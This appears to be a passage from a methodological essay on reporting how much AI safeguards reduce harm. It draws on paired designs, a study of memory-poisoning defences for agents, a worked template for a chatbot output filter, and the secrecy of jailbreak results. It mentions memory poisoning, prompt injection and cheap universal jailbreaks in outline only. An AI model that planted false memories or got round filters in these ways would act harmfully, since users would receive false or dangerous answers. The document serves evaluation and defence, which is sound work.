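Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but it leaves the details of the protocols open. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

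| Source | Status | Named comparator | Results before mitigation | Statistical uncertainty | Costs to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Proposal | The model before mitigation | Yes | No | No |
| Timm and colleagues | FAR.AI's own pass mark | No | No | Not needed to pass, but FAR.AI reports intervals | No |
| Reuel and colleagues | Voluntary tool | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
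| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Proposal | If the claim depends on one | If the claim depends on them | Partly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Developers already collect much of the missing information. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members test safeguards separately and in combination, and weigh them against the model's usefulness. None of the documents in the table requires them to publish those results in a form that lets readers calculate how much a safeguard reduces harm and how much less useful it makes the model.

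### Running both versions on the same items

The easiest way to make a comparison more precise is to run both versions on the same items and analyse the difference within each item, which statisticians call a paired design. This helps because items usually differ from one another far more than the two versions do.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) used this design to study defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information that an AI agent stores and later treats as fact. The experiment measured how much four defences impaired an agent in ordinary use, with no attacks, by testing it on questions about five long conversations with and without each defence.

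Without any defence, the agent's accuracy ranged from 48.5% on one conversation to 80.0% on another. No defence changed accuracy by more than 4.7 points on average. Someone who tested the undefended agent on the hardest conversation and the defended agent on the easiest would see a gain of more than 30 points even if the defence did nothing.

Suppose evaluators run *n* items under both conditions. Let *x* be the number that turn out better with the mitigation and *y* the number that turn out worse. Items with the same result under both conditions drop out of the difference:

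- Difference = (*x* − *y*) / *n*
- Standard error = √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)² / *n*) / *n*

One of Bhowmik's defences, the reranker, uses a language model to judge whether each memory can be trusted before the agent uses it. Among 200 questions with known answers, six went from wrong to right with the reranker and four went from right to wrong. The formula for paired results gives a difference of 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval of about 3.1 points either way. Treating the same results as two unrelated samples would widen the interval to about 9.6 points either way, and the evaluator would need more than nine times as many questions to narrow it back to 3.1. Bhowmik gave each conversation equal weight and got a difference of 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 3.8.

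Pairing helps only if everything else stays the same. In an earlier version of the study, the agent with the reranker answered questions using a different language model from the undefended agent. Bhowmik reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but a later test of the undefended agent on the reranker agent's model showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. Chance could explain the 2.9 points as well as the remaining 1.5. For the new version, Bhowmik checked the logs of every run to confirm that each request had reached the intended model. Similarly, under CONSORT, trial reports should state the treatment that patients actually received.

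Pairing also doesn't remove the randomness between runs. Another defence blocks messages that don't come from the user, but the test conversations had no record of where messages came from, so it never blocked anything and became an accidental sham control. Accuracy on one conversation still rose by 9.1 points with this defence, because the agent happened to store different memories. Bhowmik therefore doesn't treat the 4.7-point gain from a third defence, which blocked only three messages per run, as a real benefit.

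Questions about the same conversation share the same stored memories, so the 200 questions are not independent tests. Bhowmik also ran a test that treated each conversation as one unit, but with only five conversations, it could not have reached the usual level of statistical significance even if a defence had changed all five in the same direction.

In deployment, a developer can't observe the same user at the same moment under two different safety measures. The nearest medical design is the crossover trial, in which the same patients or hospitals get both treatments in turn. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compared two kinds of drug for preventing stress ulcers in 50 intensive care units. Half the units used one kind for six months and then switched to the other, while the rest did the reverse. A developer could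 similarly run two filters in different regions and swap them partway through. Using both orders stops a change over time, such as a news story that prompts dangerous questions, from favouring one filter.

The main danger is carryover, in which the effect of one treatment lasts into the next period. Users who learned to disguise their requests under a strict filter might keep doing so under a lenient one, making it look worse than it is. Some trials leave a gap between treatments to let such effects fade, but this works less well with a filter because users don't forget what they have learned. In the laboratory, evaluators can avoid carryover by starting each run with a fresh copy of the system and an empty memory.

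### Costs that accuracy doesn't show

A reported reduction in harm means little unless the report also shows how much the safety measure impairs ordinary use. Bhowmik cites a test in which a prompt injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5% because the detector mistook harmless material for attacks.

The reranker's drawbacks were less obvious. It had no detectable effect on accuracy and used 3% more tokens. But it discarded 2.2% of the memories it checked, none of which came from an attacker, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An outside reviewer who didn't know how the answers had turned out examined 50 of the discarded memories, and Bhowmik settled four doubtful cases. Only two of the 50 had content that justified discarding them, and 26 of the other 48 were relevant to the question. A correct answer became wrong in just three of those 26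 cases.

Judged by accuracy alone, the reranker would have seemed to have almost no drawbacks. Bhowmik recommends reporting how often a defence withholds legitimate material and how much computation it adds, alongside accuracy and the attack success rate. Judging whether these particular defences are worth their drawbacks would also require testing them against attacks.

### A template for stating a reduction

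The template below combines the CONSORT items with the factors that mattered in the earlier comparisons. In the invented example, a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and is considering replacing version 3 of its output filter with version 4.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparator and version | The same chatbot (model 4.2) with filter version 3, at the settings customers use. Only the filter differs. |
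| Why it fits the decision | The company will run either version 3 or version 4. It would not run the chatbot unfiltered. |
| Cases and how staff selected them | 2,000 prompts, drawn at random from the 40,000 risky questions that users sent in June. Staff did not look at how either filter had handled them. |
| Outcome and judge | An answer is harmful if it recommends a dose that could cause serious injury. Two pharmacists marked every answer without knowing which filter was running, and a third settled disagreements. |
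| Raw counts | Version 3: 120 harmful answers to 2,000 prompts. Version 4: 48 to the same 2,000. Both failed on 36 prompts, only version 3 on 84 and only version 4 on 12. |
| Absolute reduction | 3.6 points (95% interval 2.7 to 4.5) |
| Relative reduction | 60% (95% interval 48% to 69%) |
| Results at other doses | Out of 200 prompts, the number with at least one harmful answer fell from 42 to 22 after 10 attempts (48%) and from 76 to 54 after 100 attempts (29%). Skilled testers with 20 hours per filter achieved 17 of 20 goals against version 3 and 14 of 20 against version 4 (18%). |
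| Residual risk | About 960 harmful answers a month at June's traffic, down from 2,400. Potentially fatal answers in the test fell from 5 to 3, too few to show a difference. |
| Costs | In 10,000 ordinary conversations, wrongly blocked answers rose from 20 to 45. Version 4 needs 2% more computation. |
| Fixed in advance | The comparator, prompts, definition of harm and main analysis. The team added the test with 100 attempts later. |

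The intervals use the paired counts. There are 84 prompts on which version 4 did better and 12 on which it did worse:

- Standard error of the absolute reduction = √(96 − 72² / 2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.48 points
- Interval = 3.6 ± 1.96 × 0.48, or 2.7 to 4.5 points
- Standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio = √(96 / (120 × 48)) ≈ 0.13
- Interval for the risk ratio = 0.31 to 0.52, which is a reduction of 48% to 69%

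A short announcement could read: "On risky questions about medicines, the new filter lets through harmful answers to 2.4% of prompts, compared with 6.0% for our current filter. Determined users can still get round it." The headline "60% fewer harmful answers" would also be true, but it would omit that the comparison is with the current filter and that the benefit is much smaller against persistent users.

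The company can also use the completed template to weigh the harmful answers prevented against the harmless ones blocked. If the chatbot has 2 million ordinary conversations a month, version 4 prevents 1,440 harmful answers and wrongly blocks about 5,000 more harmless ones, or three or four for each harmful answer prevented. Most people would probably accept that to avoid dangerous doses, but they might not if the harmful answers were merely rude.

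As with the RAVE checklist for driverless cars, filling in every field doesn't make a comparison fair. The company could still choose a weak comparator and describe it accurately. But it would have to explain why that comparator fits the decision, and readers facing a different decision could see that they need different figures.

### Secrecy and outdated comparators

Detailed reports can help attackers, because published test prompts let them practise and a list of successful attacks is close to a set of instructions. This is a good reason to withhold prompts and transcripts, but not the name of the comparator, the counts or the intervals. Timm and colleagues published the number of universal jailbreaks in each field and shared unredacted transcripts only with the affected developers.

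Even counts can help an attacker choose the weakest model. Timm and colleagues worry that terrorists could try different models until they find one that assists them. But they estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search costs about $58, so an attacker could learn about the weakness cheaply without their report. Customers and regulators are less likely to run such tests, and they would lose more than attackers if the results stayed secret.

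When material is too dangerous to publish, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose showing it only to a confidential panel or approved auditors. The public would get a summary of the methods and results, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers saw. If even confidential review is impossible, authors could still mention the result, but they could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

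Developers also have commercial reasons for confidentiality. A company gets good publicity from reporting a 65% reduction, but it may be sued if it reports how many suicidal users received a bad answer. Auditors can help too, by checking the raw counts and publicly confirming that the percentage follows from them. They should also check that the baseline is suitable, since a correctly calculated percentage would still mislead readers if it were not.

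When a review is confidential, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 190 medical trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times as high when authors had financial ties. The study can't show that the ties caused the better results, but it is a reason to publish who paid the auditor and who chose the tests. Outside review has limits even when a company cooperates. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, and that two outside organisations evaluated the model. Key sections of the risk assessment were still redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

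Another objection is that fixed comparators go out of date. After a few years, nobody is choosing between the latest chatbot and its first release, and a reduction measured against that release may reflect the age of the baseline more than the quality of the new filter. Comparing each version only with the one before allows the gradual drift described in the discussion of marginal risk. Developers can avoid both problems by reporting results against both a fixed comparator and a current one.

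Suppose the first release of the medicines chatbot gives harmful answers to 200 of the 2,000 prompts. Filter version 4 gives 48, which is 76% fewer than the first release and 60% fewer than version 3. If version 5 then gives 60, that is still 70% fewer than the first release, but 25% more than version 4. A developer that reported only the fixed comparison with the first release could present this increase in harmful answers as a success.

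Keeping a fixed comparator takes planning. Bhowmik used a hosted model that had no fixed version number and whose method of extracting memories changed during the project. A developer can keep a copy of its own old model and run it again, but outside researchers often can't. They can store the old model's answers and have a new judge mark them alongside the new model's, but stored answers can't be used for new prompts or attacks. When a comparator has to be replaced, evaluators can run the old and new ones once on the same cases so that readers can relate earlier reductions to later ones.
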